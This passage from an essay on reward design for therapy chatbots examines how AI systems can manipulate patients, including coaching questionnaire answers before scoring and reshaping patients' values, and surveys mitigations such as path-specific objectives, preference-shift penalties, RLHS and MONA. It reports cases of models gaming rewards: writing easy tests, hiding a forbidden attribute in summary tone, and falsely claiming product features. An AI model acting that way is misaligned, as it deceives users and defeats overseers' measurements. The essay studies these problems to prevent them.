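Therapists can also influence patients' values without discussing them. *Psykologers opplevelse av hvordan deres politiske verdier pavirker terapi* (2022) is a Norwegian study based on interviews with five psychologists about their political values. Their accounts suggested that these values may affect what a therapist thinks of a client and which therapy the therapist chooses, although the psychologists found it unusual and even uncomfortable to talk about politics in therapy. Five interviews cannot establish how common this is. In a hypothetical case, one therapist might treat a warehouse worker's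 exhaustion as perfectionism, while another might encourage him to join a union.

Ethicists disagree about how openly therapists should handle such influence. Lindquist warned in a 1978 essay that therapy can free people from unrealistic demands they have absorbed, but that a therapist can also use it to subtly force new patterns on them. Tjeltveit (1999), in *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy*, argues that therapists need ethical theory to settle these questions. A Metapsychology review of the book highlights its discussion of implicit influence and of the possibilities and dangers of working explicitly with clients' moral views. A therapist who says "I think you owe your mother less than you believe" gives the patient something to argue with, but also puts professional authority behind a moral opinion. Only raising an eyebrow avoids putting that authority behind an opinion, but gives the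 patient nothing to argue with.

The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy distinguishes acting on the profession's values from imposing one's own. It advises therapists who cannot keep strong convictions out of their decisions to consult expert colleagues. A chatbot has no equivalent habit, and it may favour certain values because of the text it was trained on or because patients who adopted them reported lower symptom scores. Its developer would have to ask clinicians to check many conversations for signs that it favours particular values.

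### What makes influence manipulative

If influence is acceptable in itself, a developer still needs a way to identify unacceptable influence. Carroll and colleagues describe four considerations used in definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A chatbot that tells patients "you seem so much better than when we started" just before they receive the questionnaire illustrates all four.

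The chatbot has an incentive to make the remark if doing so lowers scores, though it may never learn to do so in training. Even without an incentive, a language model can pick up manipulative habits from novels and other human writing.

Intent is meant to separate an accident from a pattern. Carroll and colleagues count behaviour as intentional if it makes sense to describe the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about machine minds and does not excuse the designers. One test they discuss is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If further training would remove the chatbot's remark once it stopped lowering scores, the remark is there because of its effect. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends including intent in legal definitions to separate systematic manipulation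 from chance, but there is no agreed way to measure intent.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who is aware of the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. Manipulation therefore probably requires some covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes similarly between persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, and manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses.

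It is unclear how much a patient has to know about the way an app influences her. Someone who downloads a CBT app expects it to question her beliefs, but she may not know that it times its encouragement to come before the questionnaire, or that its reward depends on her answers. Asking her whether she noticed any influence would not settle the matter, since she may misunderstand how the system works or say yes because the question suggests it.

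The fourth consideration is harm. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off overall without it. Influence is not harmful or manipulative just because it appeals to emotion. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may put someone off smoking without telling them anything new, and few people would call the pictures manipulative. People can also manipulate others with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes.

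### Five tests of legitimate change

Three invented cases show how hard it is to turn these considerations into a rule. In the first, a woman's partner hits her, and a chatbot leads her to see this as something she must accept to have a stable home. In the second, a 38-year-old violinist who has failed twenty orchestral auditions stops wanting an orchestral career. In the third, a student with anorexia refuses treatment, receives it anyway and recovers.

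A good test should reject the chatbot's influence in the first case and allow treatment in the third. In the second, its verdict should depend on whether the career really is out of reach and how the violinist came to give it up. Five candidate tests give these results:

| Test | Accepting abuse | Giving up the career | Recovering from anorexia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient consented beforehand | Passes if she gave broad consent | Passes if he gave broad consent | Fails |
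| The patient endorses the change afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes if she is glad to have recovered |
| The change survives disclosure of how it came about | Probably fails | Passes if the chatbot was honest about his chances | Probably passes |
| The change responds to reasons | Fails | Passes if better prospects would have led to different advice | Unclear |
| The change serves the patient's goals, not the agent's reward | Depends on which goal | Depends on which goal | Depends on which goal |

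Consent beforehand works well for exposure therapy. A patient can agree on Monday to an exercise that she will want to abandon on Thursday, and the therapist can hold her to the plan, within limits. Consent works less well when nobody can predict the result. If the woman asked for help to "feel calmer at home" and agreed to let the chatbot challenge unhelpful thoughts, her consent could cover almost anything. She would surely have refused if the form had said that she would stop minding her partner's violence. But a form can seldom be that specific, because a therapist who meets the violinist in week one does not know what he will decide in week ten.

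The student did not consent at all. In Carroll and colleagues' account, treatment that she knows about and rejects is coercion rather than manipulation, but that does not settle whether it is justified. Doctors who treat her against her will rely on a judgment that she is in danger and that her illness impairs her ability to decide. A stricter rule, under which every version of the patient must approve, would forbid them to treat her.

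Disclosure means telling the patient what the chatbot did and why. Suppose that whenever the woman mentioned violence, the chatbot reminded her of something kind her partner had done, and that it learned to do this because her distress scores then fell. The reminders may all have been true, but if her acceptance depended on not noticing how the chatbot selected them, it should weaken when she finds out. Telling the violinist that the chatbot brought up his audition record on purpose doesn't make the record any less discouraging.

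This test has two weaknesses. First, the person who hears the disclosure has already changed, and the woman may be too convinced or too frightened to reconsider. Second, developers can disclose only what they know, and Carroll and colleagues point out that designers do not fully understand how their own systems behave.

The test for responsiveness to reasons is whether the influence would have gone the other way if the facts had been different. If the violinist had just reached the final round at two major orchestras, a good adviser would have told him to keep trying. A chatbot that discouraged him anyway, because dropping an ambition relieves distress, would fail the test. Researchers can check this more easily with a chatbot than with a therapist, because they can give it two transcripts that differ only in the audition results and compare its replies. For the woman, they could vary how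 severe the violence was. If the chatbot recommended acceptance however severe it was, its advice would not have taken her safety into account.

A strict version of this test would rule out too much. The woman who stood near the dog lost her fear through experience rather than argument, although the experience did give her evidence. The student's thinking may have changed partly because she was eating again, which is not in itself a reason to change a belief. A looser version asks whether the patient can weigh reasons better after treatment than before. The student may well pass this version, but someone has to judge what weighing reasons well means for a person with anorexia.

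The last test compares the patient's goals with the agent's reward, which is difficult because patients have several goals. The woman wants to be safe and also wants to keep her family together, so a chatbot that talks her into staying serves one of her goals. The violinist's original goal was the career, but he may also have wanted to earn a living from music, which he could do by teaching. The student wanted to lose weight and also to finish her degree.

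An easier question is whether the chatbot would act against its own reward for the patient's sake. Suppose the woman starts with a PHQ-9 score of 16. If she leaves her partner, the upheaval raises her score to 18 by week 12, but it falls to 7 within a year. If she accepts the situation, her score is 12 at both points. A chatbot rewarded for the fall in her score by week 12 earns −2 if she leaves and 4 if she stays. If the reward came after a year, it would earn 9 if she left and still 4 if she stayed. A chatbot rewarded at week 12 would therefore have to give up 6 points of reward to help her leave.

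No test in the table gives the right answer in all three cases. Disclosure and responsiveness to reasons do best because they are based on how the change came about. But justifying the student's treatment also requires a judgment about her health and her capacity to decide.

### Adaptive preferences and manufactured endorsement

Asking whether the patient endorses the change afterwards fails as a test, because the woman who has accepted her partner's violence passes it as easily as the student who has recovered. Philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A person's wants can shrink in the same way to fit what is available, without the person choosing or noticing it.

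Elster contrasted this with deliberately changing one's own wants. The violinist might tell himself that orchestral players are all miserable and that he never wanted to be one. Or he might admit that he wanted the career, accept that he won't have it and set out to become a good teacher. He gives up the same ambition either way, and his depression score might fall equally far, but in the first case he disparages the career he can't have, while in the second he finds more to value in teaching.

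Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and violence in *Women and Human Development* (2000), which draws on the lives of poor women in India. Some of these women put up with abuse because they had come to see it as part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum argues that satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to how well someone's life is going, and proposes judging by what people can do and be, including whether they are safe from assault. On her view, the woman's acceptance of her partner's violence would do little to justify the chatbot's influence.

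The idea can also lead outsiders to dismiss preferences that deserve respect. A person who becomes disabled and comes to value friendship over physical ability has also adapted to circumstances, but few people would tell them they are wrong about their own life. A woman who stays with a violent partner may have correctly judged that leaving would put her in more danger. Adaptation alone does not discredit a preference. The chatbot case is worse because the woman in that case was in danger whatever she thought about it, and because the chatbot earned reward for making her content.

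An agent can be rewarded for getting a person to endorse its influence on them, even though that endorsement is what seems to justify the influence. In their work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

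A person can also want a change beforehand and dislike the result. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but once he became a poet he would dislike the life. His consent beforehand is a reason to help him, but he wouldn't endorse the change afterwards, which is a reason to leave him alone.

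In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users how they would like to be influenced, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. They consider this a good starting point, but note that some of users' wishes conflict with companies' interests. The answers could be useful to a clinician. But if a developer added them to the reward, the chatbot could also coach patients on how to answer "Are you glad that your outlook has changed?"

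The recovered student's endorsement counts for more because other evidence supports it. Her doctors can measure her weight and heart rate, and her friends can see whether she eats with them. She has also lived both with and without the illness, so she can compare the two, although only from her recovered point of view.

### Therapists also have incentives

One could object that all this holds chatbots to a standard that human therapists do not meet. Therapists earn more if patients keep coming, and they like to hear that they have helped. Health services also judge them by patients' questionnaire scores. England's public talking therapy service counts patients as recovered when their depression and anxiety scores fall below fixed thresholds. A therapist who wants better scores can remind patients of their progress just before they fill in the questionnaire. And if value convergence is real,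 therapists have long been changing patients' values too.

The objection is right that the incentive is not unique to machines, but it affects a learning system more strongly. Detecting a 1-point effect on PHQ-9 scores takes about 780 patients. A therapist who treats 60 patients a year would need 13 years to see that many, whereas an app with 10,000 users could collect the data in one round of questionnaires. Therapists do learn from individual reactions, and may notice at once that praise cheers someone up. But a chatbot's bad habit affects everyone who uses it, rather than just one therapist's patients.

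Therapists also have motives that compete with the aim of improving their scores, including concern for the patient and fear of losing their licence. A chatbot trained only on scores has no comparable motives unless its developer builds them in. But a chatbot's conversations leave a complete record, and researchers can rerun them with one fact changed. Most human therapy takes place in private and leaves only the therapist's notes. A service could in principle use these records and reruns to supervise a chatbot more closely than it supervises its staff.

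### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act writes some of these distinctions into law. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, and the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

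The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain the ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), as a set of conditions that must all hold:

- A company or other organisation places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
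- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires significant harm, but the system need not impair an informed decision. The Commission's definition of disability includes long-term mental impairments, so the ban could cover some people with lasting depression. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this ban, although exploiting it could still fall under the first.

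The first ban can apply even if nobody meant the chatbot to manipulate anyone. The European Commission, citing the paper by Carroll and colleagues on manipulation, states that the ban covers techniques a system has learned by itself, including by gaming human feedback in training. Merely incidental behaviour falls outside the ban if the developer has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely.

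In *Recital 29* of the Act's preamble, EU legislators wrote that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, when it follows the applicable law and medical standards. Their example of such a standard is explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. If a parent or guardian has legal authority to consent for the student with anorexia, her treatment may be lawful under the Act even if she refuses it. A chatbot that leads a woman to stay with a violent partner could hardly be said to follow medical standards, and it would probably meet the condition of significant harm.

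Carroll and colleagues classify influence that a person knows about as persuasion or coercion. The same recital, however, also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. The ban might therefore apply to a companion app that a patient returns to every night even though she knows it exploits her loneliness, if the harm is serious enough.

Several of the Commission's examples involve health chatbots. A well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some to exercise dangerously hard would be illegal, even if its provider intended only to promote a healthy lifestyle. A therapeutic chatbot that takes advantage of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products could also be illegal. But a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh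 the temporary discomfort.

The smoking example is surprising because the guidelines do not say that the smokers consented. Apparently, a hidden technique can be lawful if it does people good. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, these bans are ultimately meant to protect people's ability to decide for themselves, and hidden influence can undermine this even when it improves someone's health. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission gives more weight to openness. It describes lawful persuasion as transparent about the system's objectives, and says that subliminal language lessons are not manipulative if learners understand the method and freely agree to it. By that standard, a therapy chatbot would at least have to tell patients that its training rewards lower scores.

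Companies could also abuse the exemption for treatment. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion*, an article on the OECD's AI site, warns that they may stretch "therapeutic purposes" to cover products that aren't therapy, or add therapeutic claims to their terms of service. The recital's wording limits this somewhat because it refers to medical treatment and medical standards, which a general wellness app may not meet.

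Courts may read all of this differently. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, reports that amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 added new prohibitions to Article 5. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the rules on prohibited practices as otherwise generally unchanged.

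The ban probably wouldn't cover ordinary coaching. In the 12-week example, the patient recovers 2 points less with coaching, and it would be hard to show that this is significant harm or that ticking a lower box is a distorted decision. The case for applying the ban would be stronger if coached answers led a patient to turn down further treatment and become seriously ill. Without such an outcome, a developer could comply with Article 5 and still offer a chatbot whose patients report scores a point or two better than their condition warrants.

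## Reward designs that account for influence on the patient

A developer who wants to discourage coaching without forbidding all influence can use an influence-aware reward, which models the chatbot's effect on the person who supplies the reward and discounts, limits or penalises that effect. Researchers have proposed several such designs, mostly for recommender systems and general-purpose language models. They are harder to apply to therapy because a therapist, unlike a recommender, often has to change what people believe to do the job.

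### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues proposed the path-specific objective, which gives an agent no credit for reward that it gains by changing a delicate state. The designer first decides which parts of the world are delicate and chooses a default policy, such as doing nothing. The next step is to estimate how the delicate state would have developed under that default. Training then scores each action as if the delicate state had developed that way, while everything else responds to what the agent actually did. In simplified notation, the agent looks for the action $a$ with the highest value of

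$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, $\bar a$ is the default action and $Z_{\bar a}$ is what the delicate state would have been under that action. An ordinary agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)]$, so it can increase its reward by changing $Z$.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, training scores the short path as if the person were still standing there. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because training withholds credit only for changes the agent causes.

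A penalty of 11 for barging would also solve this problem, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. They designed their method for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty, because people disagree about which values of the delicate state are better or cannot describe those values precisely. Few developers, for example, could specify how much a patient ought to want close friends.

In the 12-week example, the designer could treat the patient's way of answering as delicate and hold the coached offset at zero. Ten weeks of treatment and two of coaching would then receive a reward of 10, and twelve weeks of treatment would receive 12, so coaching would no longer increase the reward. But if the designer treated the patient's whole mental state as delicate, including the depression itself, training would score every session as if the patient's severity had stayed where the default policy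 left it. If that severity were 18, treatment would receive 0, the same as coaching or silence, and the chatbot would have no incentive to treat anyone.

Holding beliefs fixed but not mood has a less obvious drawback, which is that the chatbot can end up choosing the less effective treatment. Suppose a week of questioning the belief "I always fail" lowers severity by 1 point, entirely by changing that belief, while a week of planning activities lowers it by 0.6 points directly. With beliefs held fixed, the first week gets a reward of 0 and the second gets 0.6. The chatbot would plan activities for all 12 weeks, and the patient would improve by 7.2 points instead of 12. A cautious developer might accept that loss, which the patient would bear.

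The designer also needs an estimate of the delicate state under the default policy. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one:

- Simulate the whole system under a trusted policy. In therapy, this could be a chatbot that only hands out questionnaires.
- Use a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself, which a developer might derive from patients on a waiting list.
- Keep the delicate state at its starting value, such as the patient's way of answering at intake.

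They tried all three in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Ordinary training gradually encouraged predictable users to visit more often and made their tastes even more predictable. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed this drift by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

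The method therefore protects people only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. A depressed patient's self-esteem may be less stable. A chatbot with no incentive to lower it could still do so by suggesting a sleep diary that the patient fails to keep.

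Estimating the effect is also difficult because it requires knowing what would happen to a patient who received twelve weeks of therapy but whose way of answering developed as if they had received none. No such patient exists, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. A simulation can supply those assumptions, but the quality of the reward then depends on how accurately the simulation represents patients.

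### Penalties for induced preference shifts

A second approach still lets the agent gain reward by influencing people, but penalizes it for doing so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first train a model of users on records of what a recommender offered them and what they chose. At each step, the model estimates the user's current preferences, uses them to predict the next choice, and corrects its estimates when the prediction is wrong. The designer can then test a new policy on this model before using it with real people, and predict how it would change their preferences.

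The designer must also decide which shifts to penalise. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define good preferences. They define "safe shifts" that seem unlikely to be harmful, and treat large departures from these as suspect. One safe option is no change from the initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if people received random recommendations, which they use as an approximation to having no recommender at all. The training objective adds three scores for the same recommended items:

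$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat r(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1\, \hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})\right]$$

The first term measures the value of the items to users, using the preferences that the policy $\pi$ has produced in them. The second uses their initial preferences, and the third uses the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally.

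Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences they knew, since nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They set up the simulation so that people with certain tastes behaved more predictably and were easier to satisfy, which gave a long-horizon policy a reason to move users towards those tastes. The totals over each run were:

| Preferences used to score the items | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
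|---|---|---|---|
| Those the policy produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy had the highest score, 7.49, when its recommendations were judged by people's preferences after it had changed them. Judged by their original preferences, the same recommendations scored slightly below zero. The penalty lowered the first score by about 30% and raised the second to 6.21. Some increase was expected because the penalty rewarded scores like the second one, but the size of the increase shows that the policy could avoid most of the shift in preferences with a moderate drop in the first score.

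A therapy service could use the method if patients regularly chose between activities. Suppose a patient who longs for close friends picks social activities at first, but the chatbot gradually leads them to prefer solitary ones. The later suggestions would score badly against the patient's initial preferences, so the chatbot would lose reward. It would also lose reward for helping the violinist replace his orchestral ambitions with teaching, even if he had good reasons to. A service might obtain the baseline from a group like StayWell's, which received randomly chosen tips.

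The method is much less suited to handling report shifts. It assumes that the designer knows how preferences translate into choices, so that a change in choices reveals a change in preferences. For the PHQ-9, the equivalent assumption is that patients with the same symptoms always give the same answers, which is false when patients are coached. If coaching lowered a patient's score from 18 to 12, a model trained only on questionnaires would treat the drop as an improvement in symptoms.

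### How large a penalty has to be

If a developer can measure the coached offset in some other way, the penalty needed in the 12-week example follows from simple arithmetic. Let $\lambda$ be the penalty for each point of offset. Two weeks of coaching and ten of treatment earn $16 - 6\lambda$, and twelve weeks of treatment earn 12. Treatment alone earns more when

$$16 - 6\lambda < 12, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

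The threshold is below 1 because the chatbot gains only 2 points of reward for every 3 points of offset. Each week of coaching adds 3 points of offset but gives up 1 point of real improvement.

An estimator may detect only part of the offset. If it detects a share $q$, the penalty must exceed $\tfrac{2}{3} / q$, which is 4/3 when it detects half. This is how the two courses compare under different designs:

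| Reward | 12 weeks of treatment | 10 weeks of treatment, 2 of coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the reported score | 12 | 16 |
| Offset held at zero | 12 | 10 |
| Whole mental state held at its starting value | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 per point, whole offset detected | 12 | 10 |
| Penalty of 1 per point, half detected | 12 | 13 |
| Penalty of 1.5 per point, half detected | 12 | 11.5 |

Detecting only half is a realistic assumption. In the recommender study, the unpenalised long-horizon policy scored 7.57 points higher under the preferences it had produced than under the initial ones. The gap estimated with the learned user model was 4.30 points, or 57% of the true figure. For the gap between the produced preferences and those under random recommendations, the estimate was 41% of the true figure. Carroll and colleagues point out that the penalised policy still ranked above the unpenalised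 one in the estimates. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two finished policies, but a training penalty also has to be large enough.

If coaching takes no time away from treatment, as with a single sentence before the questionnaire, the threshold is higher, and the penalty would have to exceed 1 per point, or 2 if the estimator detected half. The same figures apply to patients whom treatment does not help, since coaching them instead loses no improvement.

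A developer cannot make the design safe just by choosing a very large penalty, because the estimator may also count real improvement as offset. If it does this with a quarter of the improvement, each point of recovery earns only half a point at a penalty of 2 per point, and nothing at a penalty of 4. If the estimator flags real improvement as often as it flags coached answers, no penalty works, because a week of coaching still earns three times as much as a week of treatment until the penalty is so large that both earn nothing.

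The sign of the offset matters too. A patient who concealed 4 points of depression at the start and later answers honestly has also changed how they answer. A penalty on every such change would penalise a chatbot for earning the patient's trust. The developer needs to penalise the gap at the end of treatment between the patient's answers and their condition, rather than the change in that gap.

### Objectives that choose whose standards count

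The penalties above still require a judgment about which preferences to protect. In their work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that reflect different choices. Three score the agent by the person's standards, one using those held at each moment, one those held at the end and one those held at the start. All three can favour harmful influence. The other five were attempts to improve on them.

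The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the standards the person would have had at that time without the AI system. Unlike scoring by initial standards, it allows for people changing their minds. But a depressed patient may go on believing for months that they are better off alone, and this objective would score the chatbot by that belief throughout. It can also lead to influence that the person comes to regret. The would-be poet in Parfit's example would keep his ambition without the assistant, so an assistant trained on this objective would push him into a life he disliked.

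The constrained objective adds up the person's ratings at each moment, but allows only policies that let the person's cognitive state develop as it would have anyway. This rules out influence by definition. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined, the only policy it allowed was doing nothing. A chatbot that cured a patient's depression would break the constraint, because it would change their mood.

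The myopic objective counts only the next reward, so it still favours a comforting remark that earns a high rating today. It also makes exposure exercises look worthless because their benefits come later.

The privileged objective scores everything by one set of standards that the designer considers correct. In therapy, these could be the patient's own standards when well, perhaps taken from a statement written between episodes of illness. Of the five, this is probably the closest to what clinicians do when they treat a patient who is temporarily unable to judge. Someone still has to decide when the patient is well, and a patient who has been depressed since childhood may never have written such a statement. Even the right standards can favour influence that leads the person away from them, as the poet's do.

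The last proposal avoids choosing between versions of the person. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state $\theta$ that the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward by the standards of $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one for which any passing alternative that is better for one version of the person is worse for another. Unlike the constrained objective, this objective permits influence.

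The condition applies to a whole course of treatment, so it can allow unpleasant sessions. Suppose the woman who is afraid of dogs rates an exposure exercise at −5, and afterwards can visit her daughter, who has a dog, once a week for 11 weeks. If she values each visit at 1, the course scores 6 and inaction scores 0, so the course passes even by the standards she has while afraid. But if she would value each visit at only 0.4 in one reachable state, perhaps after a quarrel, the course scores −0.6 by the standards of that state and fails. The treatment fails if the patient would reject it in even one reachable state, as the student with anorexia probably would while ill.

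Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between adding value very cautiously and making difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on their model and also argues that the goal of training is not fully determined until someone decides which changing preferences count. It proposes governing a system's influence in practice rather than promising neutrality. This seems right for therapy, because neither clinicians nor patients want a neutral chatbot.

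### Feedback after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know how it will turn out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards a chatbot for making people expect too much. In their method, a real or simulated person talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A second language model, called the world model, then simulates the likely result, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing it. The ratings train the chatbot in the usual way.

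In their main experiment, a shopping chatbot could see the features of three products, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, but customers had to ask about them. When the researchers trained small Llama models on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but customers made worse purchases. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions met the customer's requirement, while a model trained with hindsight said that none did.

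Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of the two trained chatbots and rate it twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

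The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. This result is strong evidence for delayed feedback in decisions with a clear right answer. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimising language models for people's well-being, extends the idea to outcomes that appear days or weeks after a conversation, such as less regret, more accurate beliefs or steady progress towards a goal.

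Some therapy conversations resemble shopping, in that bad advice can become apparent later. If a chatbot tells a patient that stopping their medication is probably fine, the patient will rate it lower after the withdrawal symptoms than they would have that evening. But unlike a television's resolution, a patient's standards may depend on what the chatbot says. A patient who has come to expect less from life can sincerely approve of the treatment in hindsight. Hindsight ratings then amount to the final objective, under which converting Bob to conspiracy theories was the best policy from the first step.

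RLHS works because the chatbot's words affect the world model's predictions only through what the customer decides to buy, so training cannot reward phrases that merely distort those predictions. In therapy, the conversation is itself the treatment, so a simulator that ignores it would reward a good session no more than a bad one unless they led to different decisions. If the simulator takes the conversation as input, training can find phrases that make it predict recovery even when the patient would not recover. Simulation is therefore better suited to evaluating advice about specific decisions, such as leaving a job, than to predicting how a session affects mood.

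### Approval before the consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach, in which the reward must not depend on what happens after the action. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent takes a step, and an overseer judges how useful that step is likely to be in the long run. Training then maximises only the reward for that step:

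$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn multi-step plans, but only if the overseer considers each step promising. The agent gains nothing by giving up reward now to exploit the measurement later, because training ignores the later reward.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software, then wrote the software itself, and was rewarded when its code passed its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests, followed by code that often failed better ones. With MONA, it earned less reward from its own tests, as expected, but its code did better on tests the researchers had withheld. Writing easy tests to earn more reward is much like a chatbot raising a patient's first PHQ-9 score so that later scores look better.

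In therapy, a clinician could read what the chatbot proposes to say and judge how much it is likely to help, without seeing the patient's later scores. If the clinician gave 1 point for a useful week of treatment and nothing for a week of coaching, the chatbot would treat the patient for all 12 weeks. It would also have no incentive to spend months lowering the patient's expectations, unless the clinician approved of the steps involved.

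That protection is lost if later results affect the approval. In a test involving loan applications, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model later decided. The trained model then learned to signal applicants' nationality, which it was not supposed to use, through the tone of its summaries. Clinicians might cause the same problem without meaning to. If a service shows them which messages tend to precede a drop in PHQ-9 scores, they may come to approve of those messages, and the system would again be rewarded for coaching.

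MONA also does not prevent harm that takes only one step. A clinician may approve "look how far you've come" because they sincerely consider it good practice or fail to notice its timing. If patients supply the approval instead of clinicians, the chatbot has the same incentive to flatter them as in the experiments on user feedback. Patients may also miss out on effective techniques, since the chatbot cannot learn from results that a technique works if clinicians do not already believe in it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

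Clinicians cannot read every message, so a service would probably train a model to predict their approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested learned approval in a toy problem where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. It found no cheating, but the agent became much worse at the intended task. These were short pilot runs in a single environment, so they are weak evidence of how learned approval would perform in conversation.

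A developer can address flattery within a single message by scoring it as a separate, visible part of the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that combine scores on a written rubric, including one for sycophancy. When researchers fitted such a model to judgments made by the language model Gemma, the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive, even though the principles guiding those judgments discouraged it. Because the researchers could see this weight, they could replace it with a penalty. The trained models' opinions of a text then depended less, though still somewhat, on whether the user had claimed to like it. The reduction also appeared for types of text not used in training.

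The equivalent for therapy might be a rubric item that checks whether the model praises the patient's progress shortly before a questionnaire. It would cover only the kinds of coaching the developer had thought of, and the model might still learn others during training.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues criticise hindsight feedback, including RLHS, because an agent can be rewarded for strategies that spoil the later evaluation. That criticism applies directly when patients evaluate their own treatment. But a chatbot trained only on clinicians' approval would keep repeating whatever clinicians currently get wrong. A service could train on such approval and use patients' outcomes only for occasional checks on whether the approved techniques work, though each correction would bring some outcome information back into training.

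### Measuring the offset in patients

None of the tests described here involved patients. They used simulated recommender users, toy problems, coding and loan tasks, and 200 people making shopping decisions. A trial in therapy would need to estimate how far patients' answers had diverged from their actual condition, and four sources of evidence could help.

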